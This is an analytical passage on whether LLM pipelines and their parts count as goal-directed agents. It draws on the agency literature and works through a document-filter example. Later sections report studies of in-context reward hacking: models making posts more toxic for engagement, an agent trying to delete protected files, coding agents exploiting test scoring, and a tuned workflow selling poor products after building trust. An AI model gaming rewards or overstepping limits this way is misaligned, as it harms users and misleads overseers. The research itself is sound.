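A steady tendency can last indefinitely without being a goal. A loaded die favours sixes on every throw, and nobody thinks it wants sixes. Some theories of desire make it hard to explain why such a tendency isn't a goal. Under Stalnaker's definition of desire, a model that usually recommends machine-written descriptions might count as wanting people to buy the products described, or as wanting machines to write more of what people read. Its choices fit both desires equally well, which is a reason to doubt that it has either.

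Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a similar case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined being in a state that made him turn on any radio he saw switched off. The tendency is perfectly steady, but it seems wrong to say that he is attracted to the idea of radios being on. They suggest that genuine attraction might require a system to reason from its basic goals to the action, which would exclude compulsions and habits.

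Bratman's account offers a more practical way to tell the cases apart. Someone who plans to buy a book has further questions to settle, such as where to buy it, and if one shop is closed, they try another. Quinn's man has no such questions to settle. He doesn't save up for radios or ask his neighbours whether theirs are on. A model's preference for machine-written text would look more like a goal if it led the model to do different things at different steps. For example, the model in the document pipeline might word its query to find such text, keep weak passages because a machine had written them, and then give them more space in the answer.

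The evidence so far fits a bias better than a goal. The models that Chen, Jin and colleagues tested did not favour their own text when answering factual questions from retrieved passages. A model with the goal of promoting machine-written text would have had an obvious chance to pursue it there.

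## Would the model decide differently if its decision had a different effect?

Suppose an electrician swaps two light switches. Someone who presses a switch to light the room will press the other one after learning of the swap, but someone who presses it out of habit may not. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy (the rule linking what it observes to what it does) if its actions affected the world differently.

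This test doesn't require a loop, a memory or any choice of steps, so even a single filter call in the document pipeline could in principle pass it.

### Acting for a reason

The definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose view Biehl and Virgo (2022) summarise in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (POMDPs are decision problems in which some facts stay hidden). We can predict a system's behaviour from the laws that govern its parts, which Dennett calls taking the "physical stance", or we can ignore the parts and treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls taking the "intentional stance". It is almost impossible to predict a taxi driver's route from her muscles, but easy if we know that she wants to reach the airport and believes the motorway is clear. For Dennett, a system counts as an agent if the intentional stance gives better predictions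 than the physical stance.

Kenton and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that agents are "moved by reasons", meaning that an agent acts as it does because it expects an outcome it finds desirable. They compare a firm with a rock. A firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

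Anyone who saw only the narrow pipe could predict the rock's behavior quite well by assuming it wanted to stop the water. To rule out such cases, the definition also covers what a system would do in other circumstances.

### The mouse and the cheese

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. There is ice on the floor, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability

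0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and a mouse that goes left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, these figures change places, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The same happens if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four. If both changes happen together, they cancel out and going right is best again.

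Kenton and colleagues use object-level variables to describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way the mouse goes, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes the rule behind it. Here, these are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds of the cheese being in each place.

The distinction is clearest when the mouse plays many rounds and learns from earlier ones. If a researcher changes the cheese's usual place in every round, the mouse can find out and adapt, because the change is to a mechanism. Moving the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has finished learning, changes only an object-level variable. The mouse can't know about this change, so its failure to respond is no evidence about whether it is an agent.

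### Finding the decision and the goal

Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure. Their first algorithm takes two variables at a time, holds the others fixed, and draws an arrow from one to the other if changing the first changes the second. For example, if the mouse adapts when the cheese moves, the algorithm draws an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule.

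The mouse also adapts to the ice, though it presumably cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Two further checks distinguish what an agent values from what it only uses.

1. The researcher cuts off the effects of the variable that the mouse seems to care about. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this example, so the mouse still adapts to changes in where the cheese is.
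2. The researcher cuts off the effects of the mouse's choice. If choosing left or right no longer moves the mouse, it has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves. A mouse that changed its rule anyway would not be doing so for the sake of the cheese.

An arrow between mechanisms is "terminal" if it passes both checks. The second algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a utility (something an agent values for its own sake) if a terminal arrow points out of its mechanism. In the example, the algorithm labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese a utility, although nobody labelled either in advance. A third algorithm does the reverse, deriving the arrows between mechanisms from a graph with labelled decisions and utilities.

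The researchers prove that the procedure finds the right graph, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose the best rule available. Under weaker assumptions, it still finds the real decisions but may also report false ones. The second algorithm can also merge two agents into one, as it does when a robot and a person share the same utility.

Kenton and colleagues also used the method to question a proposal for safer content recommenders. The proposal was to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing people's opinions. But if developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. By this test, the recommender would be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed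 way.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, although Franklin and Graesser counted it as one. If the designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent when taken together, because the two together do adapt.

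Kenton and colleagues also judge that, for most policies learned through reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy is not. During training, the policy changes according to the rewards its actions bring. Once the developers freeze it, it generally keeps acting the same way even if its actions start to have different effects. The researchers conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

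Biehl and Virgo examine only the finished machine, not how it was created. They ask whether its internal states can consistently stand for beliefs, updated by the standard rules of probability, and whether its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs and some goal. A machine with false beliefs can still pass this test if its actions would be best were those beliefs true, so failing to adapt to an unknown change does not count against it.

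A language model in a pipeline is also frozen, since its parameters don't change between calls. But a developer can describe the new situation to the model in ordinary sentences and can't do that with a thermostat. Kenton and colleagues mention that people are easy to test partly because they can be told about a new situation in this way.

### Reversing the relevance filter

Suppose the filter labels passages correctly 90% of the time. A label scores 1 if it sends a relevant passage to the last call or keeps an irrelevant one out, and 0 otherwise. The expected score per label is 0.9, so on average the filter sorts 18 of the 20 passages correctly.

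Suppose a programmer swaps the two branches by mistake, so the code drops every passage marked "yes" and keeps every passage marked "no". A label now scores 1 only if it is wrong. The expected score falls to 0.1, and on average the code handles only two passages correctly.

| Case | Change to the filter's input | Expected score | What adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells the model | None | 0.1 | Nothing |
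| The developers tell the model, and it swaps its labels | A sentence about the new wiring | 0.9 | The model's labels |
| The developers notice and rewrite the instruction | "Reply no if the passage helps" | 0.9 | The developers, and through them the pipeline |

In the first case, the model receives the same text as before, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" don't change. This alone is weak evidence against agency, because a clerk who sorts letters into two trays would also carry on as before if someone in the next room started shredding the wrong tray. But the clerk would probably hear about it eventually, while no filter call receives any information about the answers that employees get.

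The second case is the real test. The developers add a sentence such as "The program deletes passages marked yes and uses passages marked no." If the model now marks the relevant passages "no" with its usual accuracy, the score returns to 0.9. If it swaps its labels in only a share f of the calls, the score is

0.9f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.8f,

so a model that swaps them half the time scores 0.5, no better than tossing a coin.

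Only testing can show whether a particular model would swap its labels, and the answer may depend on the wording. The prompt still contains the old instruction to reply "yes" if the passage helps. A model that follows this instruction has done what the developers literally asked, and a careful employee might do the same while pointing out the problem. A fairer test would leave out the old instruction and give the model only the purpose (the employee needs a correct answer) and the effect of each reply.

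In the third case, the developers see bad answers, find the mistake and change the instruction. They could have corrected the code instead, and then the model would have received the same text throughout. Either way, the score returns to 0.9 because people adapted, as the designers of a thermostat would if they knew about the altered heater. Whether those people count as part of the system depends on where its boundary lies.

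### Is following a new instruction enough?

In both the second and third cases, the model returns different labels because it has received different text. Developers can distinguish following instructions from adapting to consequences by varying the instruction and the wiring separately. Suppose they rewrite the instruction as in the third case but leave the wiring unchanged. The model follows the new instruction and marks relevant passages "no", and the score falls to 0.1. A model that simply follows instructions scores 0.9 when the instruction and wiring match and 0.1 when they don't. A system that knew the consequences of its labels and adapted to them would score 0.9 in all four combinations of instruction and wiring.

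The model in the second case also responds only to text, but it can still meet the definition, which requires a system to respond to changes that it has information about. That information can be wrong. If the developers tell the model about a reversal that never happened, it will swap its labels needlessly, and a person would make the same mistake if someone lied to them about the trays.

A harder objection is that a very simple program could pass this test. A developer could add a line to a keyword rule that swaps its labels whenever the prompt contains the word "deletes". The rule would score 0.9 after the reversal, but only because the developer had foreseen it, so one success is weak evidence. The model would need to cope with many changes that nobody had prepared it for, such as a program that keeps only the first three passages marked "yes", or one that sends passages marked "no" to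 a colleague to check.

Kenton and colleagues' second check would make the test stricter still. Suppose the prompt adds that the program will keep all 20 passages whatever the model replies. A system that chose its labels only for their effect on the answer would then have no reason to adjust them when the developers changed what the answer should cover. If the model still adjusted them just as carefully, this would suggest that it was carrying out a labelling task rather than trying to control what reached the last call.

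Researchers also disagree about what counts as changing a policy. A frozen model always turns the same text into the same probabilities. If the sentence about the wiring is part of what the model observes, only the input has changed, not the policy. If the policy is the rule that leads from passages to labels, it has reversed completely. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They point out that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism, and that one version of the mouse example contains an agent while an equivalent version contains none. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on which variables a researcher includes.

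The second description is more reasonable for the filter. The clerk also receives news about the trays as just another input, so if responding to news didn't count as adapting, people would fail the test too.

### Agency as compression

Orseau and colleagues (2018) tried to quantify the intentional stance in *Agents and Devices*. According to Kenton and colleagues, the paper treats agency as a matter of compression. If a system acts to achieve an objective, stating the objective should allow a much shorter description of its behaviour than listing every action. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the method calculates the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device" by comparing its behaviour with that of imperfect agents pursuing many possible goals.

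Kenton and colleagues have two objections to this method. First, if a system has only a few possible behaviours, their description is already so short that no objective can make it shorter. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

The first objection applies directly to one filter call, because a "yes" or "no" takes one bit to write down and any description of relevance is far longer. But the bits saved by using the objective to predict labels add up over many calls. If half the labels are "yes" and the objective predicts each label with 90% accuracy, an efficient code needs about 0.47 bits per label instead of 1. This saves about 10.6 bits on the 20 labels for one question, roughly enough to store two letters of the alphabet. After 1,000 questions it saves about 10,600 bits, which might be enough to offset the length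 of a short description of relevance. The filter would then look more like an agent over a month of calls than in one call, even though each call works the same way as before.

### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' own measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy here means randomness. To calculate MEG, researchers choose a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For each average utility that a system could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. They then check how well the best of these policies predicts what the system does, compared with guessing at random:

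MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, and π* is a policy that is as random as possible. The sum covers every decision d. For each decision, s is the information available and n is the number of options. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

For one decision with two options, where the system makes the right choice with probability a, the best prediction is that it is right with probability a. In bits, the formula becomes

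MEG = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

A filter whose labels are right 90% of the time scores 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 ≈ 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, and a coin toss scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make the maximum 0.69, and calculate a score of 0.19 for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. In their units, the filter's score is 0.37.

The 53% result means that the filter's labels are much easier to predict if we assume that it aims at correct labels. The percentage does not measure how much of an agent the filter is. MacDermott and colleagues describe the measure as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. In a small grid world, for example, an optimal policy's score fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, because reaching a larger goal is easier and so is weaker evidence that the policy aims at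 it.

Random guessing is a low baseline, however. Suppose 18 of the 20 passages are irrelevant, and a broken filter answers "no" to all of them. It is right 90% of the time, so it also gets 0.53 bits per label, even though its answers don't depend on the passages.

The reversed wiring shows another limit of MEG. If the model isn't told about the reversal, its labels send passages the wrong way 90% of the time, but MEG is still 0.53 bits. MEG gives a policy that reliably does badly the same score as one that reliably does well, because neither is likely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying the score by −1 when a system does worse than chance would fix this. Without this correction, MEG cannot distinguish a model that swapped its labels from one that kept them the same.

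The score also depends on the rest of the program. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has a MEG of 0 for any utility it cannot affect. If the code kept all 20 passages regardless of the filter's labels, the filter would score 0 for any utility based on which passages reach the last call, even if it returned the same labels. They also advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. With enough utility functions to choose from, any policy that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score towards its own output.

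### Can goals be measured at all?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this kind is objective. Some of their counterexamples concern goals that a system can't affect, such as a mouse searching for cheese in a maze that contains none. All its routes are equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. MEG scores this mouse 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score in this maze, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. But 0 seems a reasonable result for a measure of evidence, because nothing the mouse does there could show what it wants.

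Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or simply to stop being hungry, and its behaviour fits all three goals. The filter's labels might likewise serve the goal of keeping passages that help the employee, keeping those a human assessor would keep, or obeying the instruction. In ordinary use, nearly the same labels would serve all three goals, so a measure based on ordinary use gives them nearly the same score.

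Changing the consequences can distinguish some of the possible goals. If the developers tell the filter about the reversal, it should swap its labels if it aims to help the employee, but not if it aims to obey the old instruction. Other pairs of goals will still lead to the same labels after any particular change, so an experiment can narrow down the possible goals but never to just one.

### Do language models use all their abilities?

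A filter may fail to serve a goal because it isn't aiming at it, or because it isn't good enough at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal it has been given:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result).

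A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model that could build one of 17 cm builds one of 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on tasks with three to five imaginary blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks without knowing their heights. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error, so the model needed several to get a good estimate. To find out what each model could do, the researchers also tested it on the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block.

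Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower that someone else had specified, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it.

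Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may come from a competing goal. For instance, developers may have trained a model to give short answers, which discourages repeated measurements. The models they tested date from early 2025 or earlier and are far behind today's, so the scores are out of date, but the method still works for newer models.

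Unlike MEG, this measure separates the two kinds of filter after the reversal. Guessing scores 0.5 and the model can score 0.9, so a model that swaps its labels gets (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1, and one that doesn't gets (0.1 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = −1. But a model that nobody told about the reversal also gets −1, so the measure is informative only if the model had the facts it needed.

### Changed mazes and useless keys

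In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing the consequences. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal on square grids with walls. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. They then reflected the grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, or swapped the start and the goal. A move that had led towards the goal could now lead away from it, but the task was equally hard. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance.

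The model therefore had not simply learned to favour certain directions. Its input included the new grid each time, just as the input in the second case of the filter example includes the new wiring. But each move had the same effect throughout, so "up" always moved the model up. Telling the model that "up" now moved it down would match that case more closely.

The model did less well with objects that looked useful but weren't. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of their role in games, and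 that the instructions did not always override this association.

Some of the model's mistakes may have come from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a lack of aim. The researchers trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal states. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. That figure may overstate how often the model's wrong moves fit its own picture of the grid, because the reconstruction often put the goal a square or two from its true position, which could make some bad moves look right by chance. When the researchers altered the internal states directly, the model's choice of moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they do not claim to have shown that the reconstructed picture causes the moves.

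The useless keys suggest one way a filter could fail after a reversal. Models have presumably read many examples in which "yes" means something fits and "no" means it doesn't. When asked, a model might correctly state what each answer now does, and still mark some relevant passages "yes".

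## Can the whole pipeline be an agent when no step in it is one?

A test of agency can give different results for a whole system and for one of its parts. Kenton and colleagues did not count a thermostat by itself as an agent, but they did count the thermostat and the process that created it together as one. In the document pipeline, "the agent" could mean at least five things.

| Candidate | What it contains | What earlier results can change |
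|---|---|---|
| One call | One input and one reply | Nothing |
| One step | The filter's 20 calls and the code that drops passages | Nothing |
| One run | All 22 calls, the search and the code | The material that later calls receive |
| The maintained pipeline | The program and the people who adjust it | Instructions, code and choice of model |
| The model in all its uses | Every call that any program makes to the same model | The weights, if the company trains the model further |

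A single model used in many pipelines can have very large effects. A bias toward machine-written text, for example, would affect thousands of companies' pipelines at once. But the calls exchange no information, so a bad result at one company changes nothing at another. Their combined effect is more like that of a misprint in a popular textbook than the coordinated action of an organisation with many branches.

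### Parts and layers

Franklin and Graesser write that an agent's subroutines need not be agents, for the same reasons that ordinary programs need not be. The pipeline as a whole may therefore be an agent even if a filter call within it fails every test of agency.

Some agents have smaller agents as parts. One of Franklin and Graesser's examples is Sumpy, a program that managed the files on a computer. Its parts explored the file system, compressed files, made backups, and put Sumpy to sleep when the computer was busy. Each part ran continuously and could both inspect the files and act on them, so Franklin and Graesser counted each part as an agent, and Sumpy as both one agent and a group of agents.

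They thought such a division unlikely in a system with vertical layers, where only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts. The document pipeline is close to this design. The search retrieves the passages, the filter receives whatever the code passes to it, and only the last call's reply reaches the employee. If each filter call could run its own searches and write to the employee directly, the calls would be more like Sumpy's parts.

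Some of Sumpy's parts could suppress others, which raised the question of whether the suppressed parts were autonomous. Franklin and Graesser answered that a person in jail or in a lift has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous. The filter call is harder to defend as an agent that the developer has confined, because a person can still act after leaving the lift, while a model without orchestration code does nothing until another program sends it text.

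A group of agents can also fail to be an agent. Franklin and Graesser describe scheduling programs that each represent one user and come together to arrange a meeting. The programs pursue a common goal, but they disperse afterwards, so the group lacks persistence. We therefore can't tell whether the whole is an agent just by knowing whether its parts are.

### Conditions for a whole system

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that researchers who study one model at a time underestimate what a system of models can do. They define "functional agency" by three conditions, building on Kenton and colleagues' definition:

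- The system generates actions towards an objective, using information from its environment.
- It can represent how its actions relate to outcomes.
- When that relationship changes, it adapts its behaviour in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

Each condition comes in degrees. A system may represent only correlations, or also the effects of its actions, or even what would have happened if it had acted differently. Miehling and colleagues place language models at the lowest of these levels, because the models represent only correlations between prompts and responses. They add that a model adapts to the text in its context, while a person can also reflect on a strategy and replace it. Like Kenton and colleagues, they do not count a thermostat as an agent.

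A system can have a lot of functional agency even if its parts have little. In one example, an agent divides a task and gives part of it to another agent. Each agent works towards a goal it was given, but together they have produced a goal that no person specified. As the chain of such goals grows, the original instruction constrains the later ones less.

Nothing like this happens in the document pipeline. The developer set the purpose of every call, and no step represents what happens after an employee reads the answer. Adding more calls of the same kind wouldn't change this, because none of them would receive the results either. Much of Miehling and colleagues' argument also rests on analogies with infants, brains and human groups. They describe ways agency could emerge from interaction, but they don't claim that it does so automatically.

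Philosophers have asked the same question about companies and committees. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit require any agent, including a group, to represent how things are, have aims for how things should be, and be able to act on both to make the world match its aims. The kept passages might loosely represent the rules of the office, and the instructions contain an aim. But the pipeline has no way to find out that an employee got a wrong answer, so it cannot act to correct the error.

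List and Pettit also hold that a group agent must keep its group-level judgements consistent, which voting on each point separately cannot guarantee. Suppose three model calls check the draft answer "Yes, you may bring your dog". The answer is right only if the dog is an assistance animal and the exception for such animals still applies.

| | Assistance animal? | Exception applies? | Is the answer right? |
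|---|---|---|---|
| Call A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call B | Yes | No | No |
| Call C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each call is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The members of a committee could notice this conflict and reconsider. In the pipeline, the developer has already chosen which votes the code counts, so the code returns an answer without detecting the conflict. If it counts the votes on the two conditions, it approves an answer that two of the three calls reject. A pipeline can therefore reach a verdict that most of its parts do not share, but any machine that counts votes can do the same.

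### Does the answer depend on where we draw the boundary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a frame of reference. They say that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to pursue that goal. In their view, an observer must make a choice before judging whether a system meets any one of these conditions.

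The boundary of a system can depend on the activity. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Goals are too easy to attribute, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C fits the goal of setting it to 20°C. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change, which also made it hard to say whether the filter had changed its policy.

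The reversed filter fits this view. When nobody told the model about the reversal, the system could recover only if the developers counted as part of it.

But the argument mostly restates the problem, because it doesn't identify the right boundary. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They also call the choice arbitrary, which seems too strong. Once two people agree on a boundary, they can test whether the system inside it adapts. Some boundaries also suit a purpose better than others. Studying the program is enough to predict the pipeline's next answer, but predicting whether the same mistake will still occur next year requires including the people who maintain the program.

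Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and not to the system. They think a system can be an agent only if its earlier activity changes the rules by which it transforms information. Meeting this condition doesn't prove agency, and a system with memory fails it if the rules for using that memory stay fixed.

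The document pipeline fails this condition because its thousandth question goes through the same program and weights as its first. But this depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, since the rules do change if the system includes a developer who rewrites the instructions after complaints. Kagan and colleagues mention that systems inside other systems have fuzzy boundaries. Their classes are not entirely clear either, because they put on/off thermostats in the lowest class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the middle one, although these are usually two names for the same device.

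### When results come back

A developer could add feedback to the document pipeline and keep its fixed path of 22 calls in the same order. Employees could rate each answer, and the code could add the best-rated earlier answers to the last call as examples. But employees who want to bring their dogs to work may rate answers that allow it higher, and later answers could become more permissive than the handbook.

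Reward hacking is raising a measured score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It can happen during training, but the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that it can also happen in use, where it is called in-context reward hacking. The model's weights stay fixed, but its output changes because feedback enters its input.

Pan, Jones and colleagues identified the problem in 2024 in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of their findings. When GPT-4 repeatedly revised Twitter posts to attract more engagement, the posts also became more toxic. In another test, an agent using GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

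Wan and colleagues repeated the Twitter experiment with four models. In each round, the model received its previous post and an instruction to make it more engaging. An automatic tool from Google scored the toxicity of every version. Toxicity tended to rise from round to round in 55% of the sequences of posts with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B. If toxicity had varied at random, the figure would have been about 50%.

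These percentages count rises of any size, so they don't show how toxic the posts became. GPT-3.5 judged which posts were more engaging, and no real readers took part. In a version with competition, four copies of a model wrote posts at the same time, and all four received the winning post as their next input. GPT-4's figure in this version was 69%, lower than without competition, although Wan and colleagues describe competition as strongly reinforcing the harm.

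### Why no call needs to aim at harm

None of the calls in the Twitter experiment had an instruction to be toxic. A small tendency in each round is enough to produce a clear trend. Suppose the code compares two revisions in every round, one a point harsher than the current post and one a point milder, and keeps whichever a model finds more engaging. If the model picks the harsher one 60% of the time, the average change after n rounds is

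n × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2n points.

The choice in any single round is only slightly different from a coin toss, but after 10 rounds the post is harsher than the original with probability 0.63 and milder with probability 0.17. After 100 rounds, it is harsher with probability 0.97, and by 20 points on average.

Safety training may not prevent this. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tests models in 72 simulated social institutions and reports that they mainly refuse openly harmful requests and rarely refuse when a prompt presents the task as harmlessly maximising a reward. A model has little reason to refuse a request for a more engaging post.

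Models can do better if one of the calls prompts them to consider the harm. The original loop had no step for considering toxicity. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 first list the risks of a task, then generate several candidate posts. Another model then chose one that was safe and effective. The share of sequences with rising toxicity fell from 76% to 37%.

### Tests on newer models

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, on programming problems. The model wrote a program, the pipeline ran it on some tests, and the model received one failed test and tried again. For 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected results of two tests, so a correct program would fail both, and any failure reported for it would be false.

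All six models in the experiment solved fewer problems after several rounds than at the start. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved from round to round when all the tests were right. GPT-5 tended to change its program to suit the latest failed test and change it back when correct feedback arrived. Most models reinterpreted the problem so that the false test seemed to make sense more often than they wrote the wrong answer directly into the program, which was rare.

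In the Twitter experiment, the feedback could be accurate about engagement while leaving out toxicity, whereas here it was false. Chen and colleagues call both in-context reward hacking, but "misled" better describes a programmer who trusts a faulty test. Both experiments still show that a loop can make the result worse while each call responds sensibly to its input.

*SpecBench* (2026) reports evidence closer to the original problem. On one set of programming tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex exploited the scoring in 70.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 84.0%. The gap between measured and real scores widened as the models got more steps. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that such failures come from having capable models optimise a substitute for the real goal rather than from particular training choices. Newer models can therefore still fail this way, though these results concern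 programming agents more than fixed pipelines.

### Tuning a pipeline

Most developers try different versions of a pipeline and keep the one that scores best. Suppose version A of the document pipeline answers 90% of questions correctly and gets good ratings for 80% of its answers. Version B tends to answer "yes" when the rules are unclear, so it is right only 85% of the time but gets good ratings for 84% of its answers. A developer who looks only at the ratings will keep version B. The pipeline now pleases employees more but is less accurate, although no instruction in it mentions pleasing anyone.

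*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a real case on a much larger scale. Over 15 months, developers put a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 rounds of development to increase how much people used it. They relied partly on a reward model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. In 70.7% of comparisons, it predicted that people would prefer version 12's reply, but engagement fell. The developers then decided to keep this figure below 65% in later versions. They were changing the model rather than the program around it, but people still made the correction by comparing predictions with results.

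Software can also do the tuning. A prompt optimiser tries different instructions and keeps those that score best on test questions. Other methods revise the whole program. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) mentions TRACE, which updates parts of a program using records of its runs, and ADAS, which generates new programs from an archive of earlier ones.

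Fu and colleagues' own system plays bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games against other programs. The workflow stays fixed during each game. Between games, GPT-5.5 reads the records, looks for situations the workflow handled badly, and rewrites the code. It can split one situation into two, adjust a number, fit a statistical model or replace a strategy. The system tests each revision on old records or in limited play and keeps the previous version if the new one fails.

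The researchers followed 725 rounds of development. Early on, a language model gave a verdict on about one in eleven of the decisions that did not involve writing a message, and it agreed with the code in all but one case. After round 90 these verdicts almost vanished, and code made nearly all the final decisions. The code took less than a millisecond per decision, while calls to a language model took seconds and mostly failed. The shift therefore shows only that this system could do without a model's judgement under these conditions, not that the judgement was useless.

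The finished workflow came first in the competition. The rating depended only on a player's own payoff, and the workflow became a hard bargainer. Whenever its rule for opening offers applied, it claimed 55% for itself. From round 612, it also sold a low-quality product after building up trust. None of these procedures was in the first version. Fu and colleagues caution that they have not isolated the effect of any single change, and that measuring the gains would require controlled comparisons.

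### Is the goal in the calls or in the tuning?

During a game, Fu and colleagues' workflow mostly follows fixed conditions in code. If the organisers started rewarding the players' joint payoff, the workflow would play the current game as before. Over later rounds, GPT-5.5 would read different results and would probably make the workflow more generous. The search for a higher rating happens during tuning, and the workflow carries out what was found. Kagan and colleagues' condition separates the two in the same way, since the rules change between games but not within them.

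GPT-5.5 can fairly be described as the agent in this system and the workflow as its tool, because GPT-5.5 investigates problems, writes code and reads the results. But tuning doesn't require such a capable model. An optimiser could make fixed edits to the filter's instruction, such as swapping "yes" and "no", and keep whichever version gives the most correct answers to 50 test questions.

If a programmer then reverses the filter's wiring by mistake, the instruction with "yes" and "no" swapped will give far more correct answers than the old one, so the optimiser will very probably keep it. No model call receives information about the wiring, and the optimiser only compares scores, much as a thermostat compares temperatures, but together they recover from a change that neither could handle alone.

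The tuned pipeline can therefore be an agent by the adaptation test, even though no step in it is one. It is a very limited agent, because it responds only to changes that affect the 50 test questions, and only when the optimiser runs. If the optimiser runs once a month, an employee who asks about her dog the day after the programmer's mistake still gets her answer from the faulty version.

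## Are pipelines of small calls safer than agents?

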